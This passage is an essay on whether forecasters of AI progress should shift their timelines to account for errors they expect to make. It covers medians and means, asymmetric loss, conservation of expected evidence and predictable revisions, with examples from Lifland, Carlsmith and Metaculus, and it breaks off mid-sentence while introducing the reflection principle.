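# Whether forecasters of AI progress should correct for the errors they expect to make

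## The question and the argument for correcting a forecast

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence mostly predict either when AI systems will reach some milestone or what score the best system will get on a test by a fixed date. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability is called an AI timeline. Some forecasters also say how they expect their forecast to be wrong, and often they expect progress to be faster than they predicted.

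Suppose a forecaster gives 2035 as her median date for an AI milestone and adds, "I expect to be surprised by how fast this goes." A listener could fairly ask why her date isn't earlier, since she seems able to correct now for an error she already expects. Whether she should move the date, and by how many years, depends on what she means by the remark and how good her reasons for it are.

### What a forecast contains

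A single-date forecast summarizes a probability distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to all the outcomes she thinks possible. The median is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. The two can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2032, 2035, 2045 or 2064. Her median is 2035, but her mean is 2041, because 2064 pulls the average later. AI timelines are often lopsided in this way, since a milestone that is still ahead cannot arrive before today but may arrive very late or never.

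Percentiles extend the same idea. The 10th percentile is the date with a tenth of the probability before it, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome about eight times in ten. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, provides an example in *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). Thirty-one people forecast how many of that year's predictions the report, a yearly survey of the field, would later count as correct. The pooled median was 4.01, and the middle half of the probability lay between 3.02 and 4.95. The report counted five. The forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, was about +1, and the outcome fell just above the 75th percentile, as a quarter of outcomes should.

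The sign of an error depends on whether the forecast is a score or a date. Faster progress than expected gives a positive error for a score but a negative one for a date, because the milestone arrives in an earlier year than forecast.

Most score forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to test successive AI models. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the guest explains that models do poorly on a new benchmark at first and then improve. Because the tasks usually come from one domain or are similarly difficult, a benchmark is a poor measure of progress over many years. Forecasts of benchmark scores therefore resolve quickly, meaning that their outcomes are soon known. This makes them convenient for measuring errors, but they are fairly different from a forecast that something will happen in 2035.

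Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, reported in *AI Forecasting* how his predictions for 2023 had fared on two benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he had thought likely.

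Bias is the average error over a class of forecasts, while noise is the error that cancels out over many forecasts because some are too high and others too low. Eli Lifland, a prolific competitive forecaster, gives an example of bias from outside AI in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), which reviews his record on several platforms. After the first wave of Covid-19, he consistently underestimated the later waves, and he attributes the mistake to a naive model of herd immunity.

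Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. A columnist at the newsletter Slow Boring, scoring his own predictions, explains it in the usual way, that seven of ten things given a 70% chance should happen. He adds that errors are inevitable but would ideally fall evenly on both sides, and that his own had not. A forecaster can be well calibrated over a career and still be biased on one class of question, if that class is a small part of the record.

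A superforecaster is a generalist selected for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. When someone called Lifland a superforecaster, he replied, under the name elifland, that the title did not apply to him. He added that some people now use it more loosely, for any forecaster with a good general track record.

### Three meanings of the remark

"I expect to be surprised by how fast this goes" can mean (a) that the outcome will come earlier than the forecast, (b) that the forecaster will revise the forecast to an earlier date before the outcome is known, or (c) that the outcome will be far from the forecast in either direction.

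A forecaster who expects the milestone to come earlier than her median of 2035 could mean two things. If she means that it will *probably* come before 2035, say with a probability of 65%, then 2035 is her 65th percentile, and she has mislabelled it as her median. If she means that it will come early *on average*, she is making a claim about the mean, which can be far from the median. The person with the five equally likely dates thinks an arrival before her median of 2035 exactly as likely as one after it, but on average she expects the milestone to arrive six years later than that median. Someone with a long late tail can thus think an early surprise quite likely and still expect, on average, to wait longer than her median.

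Forecasters sometimes revise a forecast before its outcome is known. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published predictions for that year. By early March, she judged her software-engineering forecasts to be much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Lifland moved his median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033 in a single revision. Both revisions were towards faster progress, but that doesn't mean either forecaster had expected to revise in that direction. Under the rule of conservation of expected evidence, a coherent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Joe Carlsmith argues, though, that some reasonable views of AI risk lead people to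 expect to become more worried, for instance when the danger depends on something likely that hasn't happened yet.

A forecaster who expects to miss widely thinks her interval is too narrow. On questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus reports how much probability a forecaster had put on values that he thought more likely than the true one. Lifland found too many of his outcomes in the top band, at 95 to 100%, and concluded that his tails were on average not long enough. A wider distribution would correct this, and the median can stay where it is. A forecaster can also be surprised in both directions by a single event. The Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) prefaces a discussion of AI timelines with the economist Rudiger Dornbusch's maxim that things take longer than you expect and then happen faster than you thought possible. A forecaster who has this in mind may be talking about the pace of events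 once they start, in which case we can't infer from her remark whether 2035 is too late.

### The argument in premises

The case for correcting is easiest to state for the early-outcome reading. It has three premises.

- **P1.** I expect my forecast to err in a given direction.
- **P2.** That expectation is better founded than the forecast it criticises.
- **P3.** A forecast should equal what I expect, all things considered.
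- **Conclusion.** I should move the forecast now, by the expected error.

Let *f* be the forecast, *T* the date the milestone arrives, and E an average weighted by the forecaster's present probabilities. The expected error is E[*T* − *f*]. Suppose the forecaster expects an error of minus three years. By P3 the forecast should be E[*T*], which equals *f* + E[*T* − *f*], so 2035 becomes 2032. This correction works if 2035 was a mean. If it was a median, the average error is the wrong quantity to use, and she needs to find the date that splits her probability in half after accounting for her own bias.

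In either case, the correction has to cover the whole expected error. If she moves to 2032 and says she still expects to be surprised by the speed of progress, the same argument applies to 2032. Either she underestimated the error or she was describing a mood, which no change of date would correct.

P1 alone supports very little. She may expect an error only because of a hunch formed after one bad year, while her forecast rests on months of modelling. P2 is needed to settle which of the two judgements should give way. It is also the premise people most often leave unstated, since someone who says "we keep being too slow" rarely compares the evidence for that claim with the evidence for the date.

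Under the revision reading, the argument needs an extra step from "I will later forecast an earlier date" to "the milestone will come earlier". That step holds only to the extent that the forecaster's later opinions will be better than her present one. Under the wide-miss reading, P1 is false because she doesn't expect her error to be in any particular direction.

### The exchange under Lifland's retrospective

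In 2022 a commenter and Lifland briefly debated this question under *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Lifland had reported that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. He had also shortened his timeline for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. He had previously put the chance of its arrival at a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. His new estimate was about 20% by 2036, with a median near 2050 and a long late tail.

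The commenter concluded that one should probably expect human-level AI to come sooner than forecast, because progress seemed to have been faster than all the earlier forecasts predicted. The commenter also concluded that one should rely more on the outside view (the general rate at which hard technical problems have been solved in the past), because the inside view (a detailed model of how this particular technology will develop) had mostly failed.

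The same errors can lead a person to shift the old forecast, or to trust it less and rely on something else, and these two corrections may give different dates. The commenter's outside view, based on an admittedly sketchy collection of dates on which people had solved grand technical challenges, gave a median of about 35 years. Counted from 2022, that is 2057, seven years later than Lifland's median. The commenter would then have adjusted downwards for the speed of machine learning, but didn't say by how much.

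Lifland wrote the reply himself, since its writer calls the retrospective his post and repeats its median of about 2050. He did not think that anyone should update too strongly on so few data points. He weighed them against an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts about AI, which had found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community expected *more* progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that finding.

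The analysis appears to be *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), by Charles Dillon of Rethink Priorities, which covered 64 resolved questions. Among the 16 questions with a numerical answer and a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI development, Dillon counted eight that resolved faster or less safe than forecast and eight that resolved slower or safer. Open Philanthropy (2023) later summarized the analysis's result much as Lifland did.

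Lifland had already made a correction of his own. He told the commenter that the MATH result was among the reasons his median had moved sooner, along with reflection on his own hesitancy about short timelines. In the post he wrote that he should also update a bit "on the meta level" about how reliable his scepticism was, which applies P1 and P2 on a small scale. The disagreement is therefore about how large the correction should be and the risk of counting the same evidence twice. If the 2050 median already includes the lesson of MATH and MMLU, then shifting it further because forecasts have been too slow would use the same two misses again. If it includes only part of the lesson, some of the commenter's correction is still due. Lifland could not say which is the case. He called his method of turning benchmark surprises into changes of timeline very brittle, an intuitive adjustment for how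 surprising a result felt, with no clear model behind it.

Later opinion has moved toward the commenter's view. Lifland had started roughly from Cotra's 2020 report on the computing power that human-level AI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that report's headline, a timeline centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible and about twenty years too late. But that judgment is based on a comparison with what informed people now expect, and they may also be wrong.

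### What bears on each premise

Resolved forecasts are the direct evidence for P1, because only they show the direction and size of each error. A series of revisions supports P1 only if we also assume that the revisions moved closer to the truth. The share of outcomes that fall outside the stated intervals is evidence for the wide-miss reading, but by itself it does not support shifting a forecast in either direction.

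The number of errors and their independence matter for P2. Progress will be faster than both of two unbiased, independent forecasts one time in four, so two misses in that direction are weak evidence of bias, although very large misses are stronger evidence. The errors on MATH and MMLU were probably not independent, since Lifland attributes both partly to overlooking the many easy improvements that researchers were likely to find once the language model GPT-3 had drawn them to the field. The choice of comparison class matters as much as the number of errors. In a discussion of its own AI record, Metaculus cautions that good results across all its AI questions do not guarantee accuracy on any particular one, and says that how best to choose past questions for judging a track record is an open problem. Lifland and the commenter disagreed about this choice, with one giving extra weight to two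 benchmarks and the other also giving weight to a broad set of questions.

P2 also depends on whether the forecaster can say why she errs. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the writer had assumed that AI systems could handle software tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check than on METR's standard set. The ratio now looked more like twenty, so the writer could replace the number and redo the forecast. If a forecaster still expects to err after making such corrections, she expects mistakes that she cannot locate, and she can estimate those only from her record and her judgement of herself.

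The relevant evidence for P3 is how the forecaster arrived at the published number. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which forecasts when an AI system will be better at coding than the best human engineers, separates the output of its models from an "all-things-considered" forecast that also allows for factors such as geopolitics and the wider economy. In April 2025 the two models gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028, while his AI 2027 all-things-considered median was 2030. If 2035 is the output of a model, a forecaster can say "I expect to be surprised" without contradiction, because she may just be describing an adjustment she has yet to make. But if 2035 is already her all-things-considered median, she contradicts it when she says the milestone will probably come sooner.

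Sometimes a published forecast is not quite what the forecaster believes, because the platform limits what he can enter. Hypermind, where Lifland forecast MATH and MMLU, capped the width of the distributions users could enter on some questions. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his interval for MMLU would have contained the result without the cap. His MATH forecast had not reached the cap, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if the site had let him enter a more flexible distribution.

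## Expected errors and predictable revisions under the probability calculus

By premise P3, a forecast should equal what the forecaster expects, all things considered. Probability theory fully supports this for errors in predicting the outcome. It constrains revisions much less, because it only requires them to average zero in expectation. A forecaster can be 80% sure that her next revision will be upward and still have no reason to raise her forecast today, because a less likely but larger downward revision can balance it.

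### Expected errors in the outcome

A forecaster who says her median is 2035 but gives 65% to earlier dates has misstated her median, and how far she should move it depends on how that 65% is distributed. If she spreads it evenly over the eight years from the start of 2027, her cumulative probability reaches 50% a little over six years in, so her median is early 2033. If she instead spreads it evenly over 2033 and 2034, her median is the middle of 2034.

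A forecast of the mean is easier to correct. If a forecaster states a mean of *m* but expects an error of *b* years, her mean is really *m* + *b*. Moving to *m* + *b* makes her forecast consistent, but it will also make it less accurate if she is mistaken about her own bias.

The one real exception is a point forecast deliberately set above or below what the forecaster expects, because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. A firm that runs out of stock may lose customers for good, while a firm that orders too much only pays for storage, so it makes sense to plan for somewhat higher sales than the firm expects. The econometrician Clive Granger analysed such cases in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), and suggested adding a constant to the usual prediction to allow for the difference in costs.

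Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, discuss the case where the loss grows in proportion to the error. If the loss is *a* for each year the milestone comes later than forecast and *c* for each year it comes earlier, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the date by which the milestone has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *c*) of having arrived. When *a* and *c* are equal, that date is the median.

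We can apply this to the five equally likely dates used earlier (2029, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2064). Suppose the forecaster advises an organisation for which a year of being caught unprepared is three times as bad as a year of being ready too soon. The share is then 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, and her running total of probability passes a quarter at 2032. Planning for 2032 gives an average loss of 11.4 units, compared with 13.2 for her median of 2035. She would be wrong to "correct" the 2032 date, even though she thinks it 60% likely that the milestone will come later and on average expects it nine years later.

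Some forecasters would instead rather look slow for predicting a milestone too late than foolish for predicting it too early. If being a year too early is twice as bad for a forecaster as being a year too late, the share is two thirds and the date to publish is 2045. She can truthfully say that the milestone will probably come before 2045, since she gives 60% to the three earlier dates. Her beliefs need no correction, but she ought to tell her readers that 2045 is not her median.

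Christoffersen and Diebold show that the right offset generally depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If her distribution is normal and an error is three times as bad when the event comes before the forecast date as when it comes after, the best date is about two thirds of a standard deviation before the mean. That is 2.7 years if the standard deviation is four years and 5.4 if it is eight. These adjustments apply only to the single published forecast. She has no reason to adjust her percentiles or probabilities because some errors are worse than others, and a reader who has the whole distribution can apply his own weights to the errors.

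### Conservation of expected evidence

Now suppose the forecaster says that she expects to revise. Let *H* be the claim that the milestone arrives by the end of 2035, and let *E* be something she may observe in the next year, such as a new AI system passing a difficult test. *H* can come true with *E* or without it, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not-*E*).

Each term on the right is the probability of an observation multiplied by the probability of *H* given that observation, which gives the law of total probability:

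P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not-*E*) × P(not-*E*).

The left-hand side is her probability now. If she intends to adopt P(*H* | *E*) when she observes *E*, and P(*H* | not-*E*) when she doesn't, the right-hand side is the average of the probabilities she may hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, named this equality in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The result is older, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* credits it to Goldstein (1983). It is a case of the law of iterated expectations.

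Subtracting her present probability from both sides gives a more useful form:

P(*E*) × (the rise if *E*) = P(not-*E*) × (the fall if not-*E*).

A forecaster can expect her probability for a claim to rise, as long as a likely small rise is balanced by an unlikely large fall. Suppose she is nearly certain of a universal law. A single counterexample would destroy her belief, and every day without one strengthens it slightly, so she should be as confident that her belief will rise as she is in the law itself. People often remember the rule as "you can't predict which way you'll update", which is the first mistake that Abram Demski (2019) corrects in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He says it is often roughly true, and exactly true when someone starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

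Carlsmith gives an everyday example. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result in the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your probability is about to go up. That doesn't justify raising it now, because the likely gain of one percentage point is offset by a 1% chance of a 99-point drop.

His main example, from 2023, is about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her risk today should be

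0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

She has an 80% chance of revising upwards by 8 points and a 20% chance of revising downwards by 32. Weighted by probability, each change is 6.4 points, so her average revision is zero. Her right forecast is therefore 42%, even though she knows it will probably look too low once the model is out.

The same rule applies to forecasts of a mean date. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 80% likely that current methods are enough to reach a milestone. She expects it on average in 2033 if they are enough and in 2063 if they aren't, so her mean is 2039. If she will find out next year which is the case, she has an 80% chance of moving her mean six years earlier and a 20% chance of moving it 24 years later. She can consistently say "I will probably shorten my timeline" and should still keep her mean at 2039.

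The rule extends to the whole distribution. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* poses a puzzle about an event with an unknown chance of success. You start with a particular distribution for that chance, a gentle hump centred on one half, and are asked what distribution you expect to have, on average, after seeing two trials. The answer is the hump you started with. Two successes have a probability of 30%, two failures 30%, and one of each 40%, and the three resulting distributions, mixed in those proportions, add up to exactly the original. Most of the statisticians who tried the puzzle got it wrong. A typical wrong answer was a narrower hump, on the grounds that you would expect to see one success and one failure. Even if a forecaster is sure that she will know more in a year, that gives her no reason to narrow her interval now.

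Evidence tends to lead people towards the truth, but a forecaster who believes progress will be fast should not expect it, on average, to make her forecasts faster, because she might be wrong. Bayesian Spectacles illustrates this with two rival models, each of which starts at 50%. On average, the evidence will raise the first model's probability to 60% if that model is true, and lower it to 40% if the second is true. The forecaster doesn't know which is true, so the probability she should expect to give the first model is still 50% on average.

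### When an expected rise shows a mistake

Carlsmith wrote about these rules because he thought he had been breaking them. He attributes this to people's tendency to judge distant things abstractly and then react strongly when they encounter them. Suppose the person in his example had skipped the calculation and put the risk at 10% by gut feeling. Or suppose she had done the calculation without much feeling for what a scary-smart GPT-6 would be like, and had put the risk given such a model at 20% instead of 50%. Her total would then be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When the model arrives, her estimate rises to 50%.

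She is now open to a losing bet. Carlsmith has someone ask her today to agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She thinks that the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so she agrees. Then the model arrives, the sale goes through, and by her own new estimate she has sold a $50 ticket for $30. The buyer could go a step further and offer it back to her for $49. She would accept, and would be $19 poorer whether or not the catastrophe happened. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about the end of the world.)

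The bet shows that the forecaster's two opinions are inconsistent, but not which one she should change. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will go up once he has boarded, and Carlsmith agrees that he shouldn't raise it beforehand. Whether a forecaster should defer to her later self depends on whether she has good reason to trust that self, and the reflection principle assumes that she does.

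Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from AI was inconsistent with how frightened he expected to be once advanced AI existed. His report put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Almost all of the risk came from worlds with such systems, so his figures implied that once they existed he would put the risk at 5/65, or about 8%. But when he imagined having machines in front of him that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he thought he would be considerably more frightened than that. If he expected to put the risk at 20% at that point, his overall estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. He more than doubled his estimate soon after the report came out.

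What he did there can be turned into a general limit. Let *p* be a person's present probability for some claim, and ask how likely it is that her probability will one day be *x* times as large. Imagine that she plans to stop investigating the first time it reaches *xp*. Her probability when she stops must still average *p*. The cases in which she gets to *xp* contribute at least *xp* times their chance to that average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. So

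*xp* × P(ever reaching *xp*) ≤ *p*,

and the chance of ever reaching *xp* is at most 1/*x*. She can't think it more than 50% likely that her probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold.

The limit is strictest for people with very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Carlsmith points out that anyone with this estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever finding evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. The same limit applies at the other extreme. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they should think it at most 1% likely that they will ever raise their probability of survival to 1%.

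Carlsmith also uses the limit in reverse, to find the minimum for a current probability. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe below one in a thousand because the argument for it has never appeared in a leading scientific journal. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, and that this would raise her estimate above 1%, then to be consistent her estimate must already be above 0.1 × 1%, or one in a thousand.

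The same method applies to our forecaster's median of 2035, which means that she gives a 50% probability to an earlier arrival. If she also thinks it 80% likely that within two years she will give arrival before 2035 a probability of at least 70%, she has contradicted herself, because her current probability must then be at least 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. She has to raise it to at least that, and 2035 can no longer be her median. But she does not contradict herself if she says only that her *median* will probably be earlier in two years. A median before 2035 would mean only that she gives the earlier dates at least 50%, and 80% of 50% is 40%, which is less than the 50% she gives them now.

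Carlsmith warns against using the limit as a reason to resist large revisions. A sceptic who has gone from one in five million to 20% need not lower his estimate again just because so large a change was unlikely. His old number may simply have been much too low, and he may never have had a considered view of how it would change. By the same rule, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely in 2021 that his own 5% would double. He allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but thinks he may also just have been wrong, in which case it is best to admit it.

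### Predictable revisions that call for no shift

People usually expect to move further towards what they already believe. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) illustrates this with the 2022 French presidential election. Someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning that January would expect the next piece of news to be good for him, because they thought he would probably win. Good news might raise their forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of these forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60%. If the good news keeps coming, their forecasts will climb steadily even though they made no mistake at any stage.

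The AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith two cases in which people should expect to move *away* from what they believe. In one, you are in a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. But there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign after a mile and raise your estimate of that risk to 10%. You expect to become more worried about something that you think probably won't happen. The expected change in your estimate is still zero, since an 80% chance of going up 2 points balances a 20% chance of going down 8.

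Her other example is a long drive planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance of being cancelled. As three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, the probability that you will have an accident today rises a little. Once you are on the road, it falls as the remaining distance shrinks. You could predict this pattern at breakfast, but it would give you no reason to change your estimate then.

Carlsmith thinks some moderate views about AI follow this pattern. A person may believe that we will probably build human-level AI by 2070, that it will then carry a small chance of disaster, and that we won't get good evidence about the danger until late. This person should expect to become more worried over the coming decades and then, most likely, relieved. But the worry can't grow by much. In the boat example it grows by 2 points, and a passenger who jumps to 50% because there was no sign must either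 have learned something about the size of the waterfall or have misjudged it at the start. The example also assumes that passengers can't hear from a mile away whether the waterfall is a big one. If they could, the reassuring evidence would usually arrive along the way.

The passage of time can produce the same kind of drift in a forecast of a date. Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard of 7% a year, meaning that until it happens, its chance of happening in any short period is 7% times the length of the period in years. The chance that it arrives within the next twelve months is 6.8% rather than 7%, because it can only arrive once. The median wait is ln 2 / 0.07, about 9.9 years, and the mean wait is 1 / 0.07, about 14.3 years.

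If a year passes without the milestone arriving, the hazard is unchanged, so the median wait is still 9.9 years, now counted from a year later. The forecaster therefore moves her median date back by a year. Until the milestone arrives, each year has a 93.2% probability of ending with the same revision. Someone who saw only her published dates might conclude that she is persistently too optimistic about AI and slow to learn from her errors.

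Her mean date shows why she is not. If the milestone does not arrive during the year, which has a probability of 0.932, her mean date moves one year later. If it does arrive, which has a probability of 0.068, it arrives on average about halfway through the year. Measured from the start of the year, her mean date then moves 13.8 years earlier, from 14.3 years away to about half a year away. The expected shifts in the two directions, 0.932 × 1 and 0.068 × 13.8, are both about 0.93 years, so they cancel, and she could not have done better by moving her date at the start.

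The expected changes in her median don't cancel out. An arrival brings the median forward by only about 9.4 years, which contributes 0.068 × 9.4, or about 0.64 years, to the average change. Her median therefore moves later by about 0.3 years per year on average, although she is making no mistake. Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities and means, but people who publish AI timelines mostly give medians, which can drift even on average.

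A third way to forecast the same milestone is to give the probability that it will arrive within a fixed ten years. This starts at 50%. If the milestone has not arrived, the probability falls to 47% after one year, 30% after five and 7% after nine. Each small fall balances the chance of a jump to 100%. Lewis says that users of forecasting sites routinely lower their probabilities a little in this way as time passes. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) explains that this only appears to breach conservation, because time passing without the event is itself evidence. The post recommends working out in advance what your forecast will be at each later time, given what you know now. A forecaster can then use this baseline to see whether she has changed her forecast for any reason other than the passage of time.

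Some published timelines start from yearly chances of this kind. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model by Davidson that multiplies together the chances of *not* reaching human-level AI in each year up to 2036, given that nobody had reached it before. His central estimate of the chance of arrival by 2036 was 8%. A constant hazard of 7% a year gives a much higher chance, and the hazard is probably not constant for many AI milestones. If people can see a milestone getting closer, its hazard rises over time, and a year without it moves the mean arrival date later by less than a year. But if the forecaster is unsure of the hazard, a year without the milestone is also evidence that the hazard is low, and the mean may move later by more than a year.

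The drift discussed so far has not been towards *earlier* dates, which is the direction people have in mind when they say they expect to be surprised by the speed of AI. Drift in that direction can also occur without any error in reasoning, as with the forecaster whose mean of 2039 would probably move to 2033. Lewis attributes this pattern to skew. Waiting times can't be negative but can be very long, so the mean lies well beyond the most likely values. Usually the forecaster learns that she is in one of the more likely cases, and her mean moves earlier. Occasionally she learns that she isn't, and it moves much later.

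Both patterns are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that a rational person's beliefs should move up and down at random. Thomas Kwa defends a version of this idea in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. For a coherent person, the average squared change in a belief from start to finish equals the sum of the average squared changes along the way. A belief that starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100% has a squared change of 0.25. A step of one percentage point contributes 0.0001, so it takes 2,500 such steps on average to reach certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps every week.

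In the discussion under the post, Lawrence replied with the example of another person who is also at 50%. She spreads the chance of catastrophe evenly over the next ten years and expects no other evidence. Her probability falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and it could move by more than one point only in the week of the catastrophe. Both people are coherent. Kwa and Lawrence agreed that some reasonable models imply one-point changes in most weeks and others don't, and that Lawrence's all-or-nothing model rarely fits anyone who follows a subject closely. We therefore can't tell from the shape of a graph whether the person who drew it is reasoning well unless we also know what evidence they expected to receive and when.

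### The dispute over "just update all the way"

Some people take conservation of expected evidence further and tell anyone whose probability has crept in one direction for years to notice the trend and "just update all the way". An early wording of the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* was close to this advice, which it gave as "just go ahead and update now" for readers who could anticipate moving in a particular direction. Later versions stressed that the size of a change matters as well as its direction. Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky complains that other people take years to move in predictable directions, and says that a sane person's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk".

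The advice to correct for expected errors is right when the forecaster already has the information that will later move her but hasn't used it. The clearest sign is that every result she can imagine would push her the same way. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* describes this feeling in hindsight, after learning more about a subject, and notes that it seemed to break the conservation rule. Feeling it in advance does break the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, but says she will go up to 30% if the next generation of AI models is mediocre and to 50% if it is good. Her current forecast should be an average of 30% and 50%, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, so it can't be 20%. She should already be at 30% at least, however good she expects the models to be, and at 40% if she thinks the two results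 are equally likely.

Carlsmith noticed a milder case of this error in himself. In 2023 researchers released a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the pictures, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But if asked a year before, he would have said he was very likely to see something like this, and a friend had told him months earlier that it was coming. An event he had expected so confidently should have changed his belief only slightly. He hadn't thought it through when his friend told him, so he was making the adjustment late.

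*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a similar case, though the post mostly argues against the slogan. A person may rest their whole view on one specific thing they think AI can't do. If AI then does it, they should move straight to what they would have believed without that obstacle. If they instead retreat a little and find a new obstacle each time, their view will move slowly and predictably, and the people telling them to update faster will be right.

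The post mainly argues that a slow climb may have a quite different cause. Suppose you believe that AI will end in catastrophe unless someone finds a way to make it safe, and that a solution could turn up at any time. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so your probability of catastrophe rises slightly. If someone finds one, your probability will fall sharply. The small chance of a large fall offsets the likely small rise, so you have no reason to raise your probability now to the level it would reach if no solution were found.

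The slogan "update all the way" fails for the milestone with the 7% hazard. The forecaster's median has moved one year later in each of the last several years, and she expects it to do so again. To follow the slogan, she would have to jump to the end of the trend, but the trend has no end because the median keeps receding for as long as the milestone doesn't arrive. She would therefore have to forecast that it will never arrive. Her probability of arrival within ten years would fall from 50% to zero, and she would be completely wrong about half the time. The trend she is extrapolating includes only years in which the milestone doesn't arrive, and she doesn't know that next year will be one of them.

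Lewis calculates how this kind of mistake affects a forecaster's score, using ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90%. A bolder forecaster notices that the crowd's numbers usually drift upwards and says 99% on all ten. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd moved towards her forecast as the evidence arrived. But her Brier score, a penalty based on the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the results, is 0.196, while the crowd's is 0.180. Lower is better, so she does worse overall because of the one event that didn't happen. Anyone who judged her after the first few questions, or only by whether the crowd had moved towards her, would have thought she was the better forecaster.

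A steady trend can also mean that a person has moved too far. A commenter under the same post against the slogan describes someone who hears that one acquaintance after another has come to believe some technical claim. Each conversion is a reason to take the claim more seriously, but the acquaintances may all be relying on the same piece of evidence. Suppose they are, and that this evidence should double the listener's odds, raising their probability from 10% to 18%. If the listener instead doubles the odds once for each of five acquaintances, they reach 78%. Their probability has risen steadily, but they should now lower it to 18%.

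Forecasters can make another error of this kind when they respond to news about AI. Demski points out that the alternative to making an observation is not making it, which may just mean hearing nothing. A forecaster who shortens her timeline whenever a company announces a breakthrough should lengthen it slightly in the months when no company does. If she only reacts to announcements, her forecast will drift towards earlier dates even if progress is no faster than she expected. She would be right to expect these revisions, but moving her date earlier in anticipation of them would make her forecast worse.

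Another commenter under the post objected that nobody can know what "all the way" means until the updates have stopped. That is fair if we have only the trend. But a forecaster who knows her own reasons can list what she might learn over the next year, estimate how likely each thing is, and write down the probability she would hold after learning it. If the average of those probabilities, weighted by likelihood, matches her current probability, she should leave it alone, however sure she is of the direction in which it will move. If it doesn't match, the difference is her expected revision, and she should either adjust her current probability to match the average or change one of the estimates on her list. According to the post against the slogan, outsiders can rarely do this for a forecaster, since few people publish their full reasoning and even fewer read it through.

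## Whether forecasters can trust their own judgement that they are biased

According to premise P2, a forecaster's expectation of error is better founded than the forecast itself. She makes both judgements, so she needs some reason to trust her belief that the forecast is too late over the forecast. She may expect to know better later, or have grounds to distrust her current reasoning.

### Deferring to a later self

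Under the reflection principle, if you learned that your future probability for a claim would be *r*, your present probability for it should be *r*. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in *Belief and the Will* (1984), a year after the statistician Michael Goldstein published a closely related result about expectations. In symbols, for a claim *A*,

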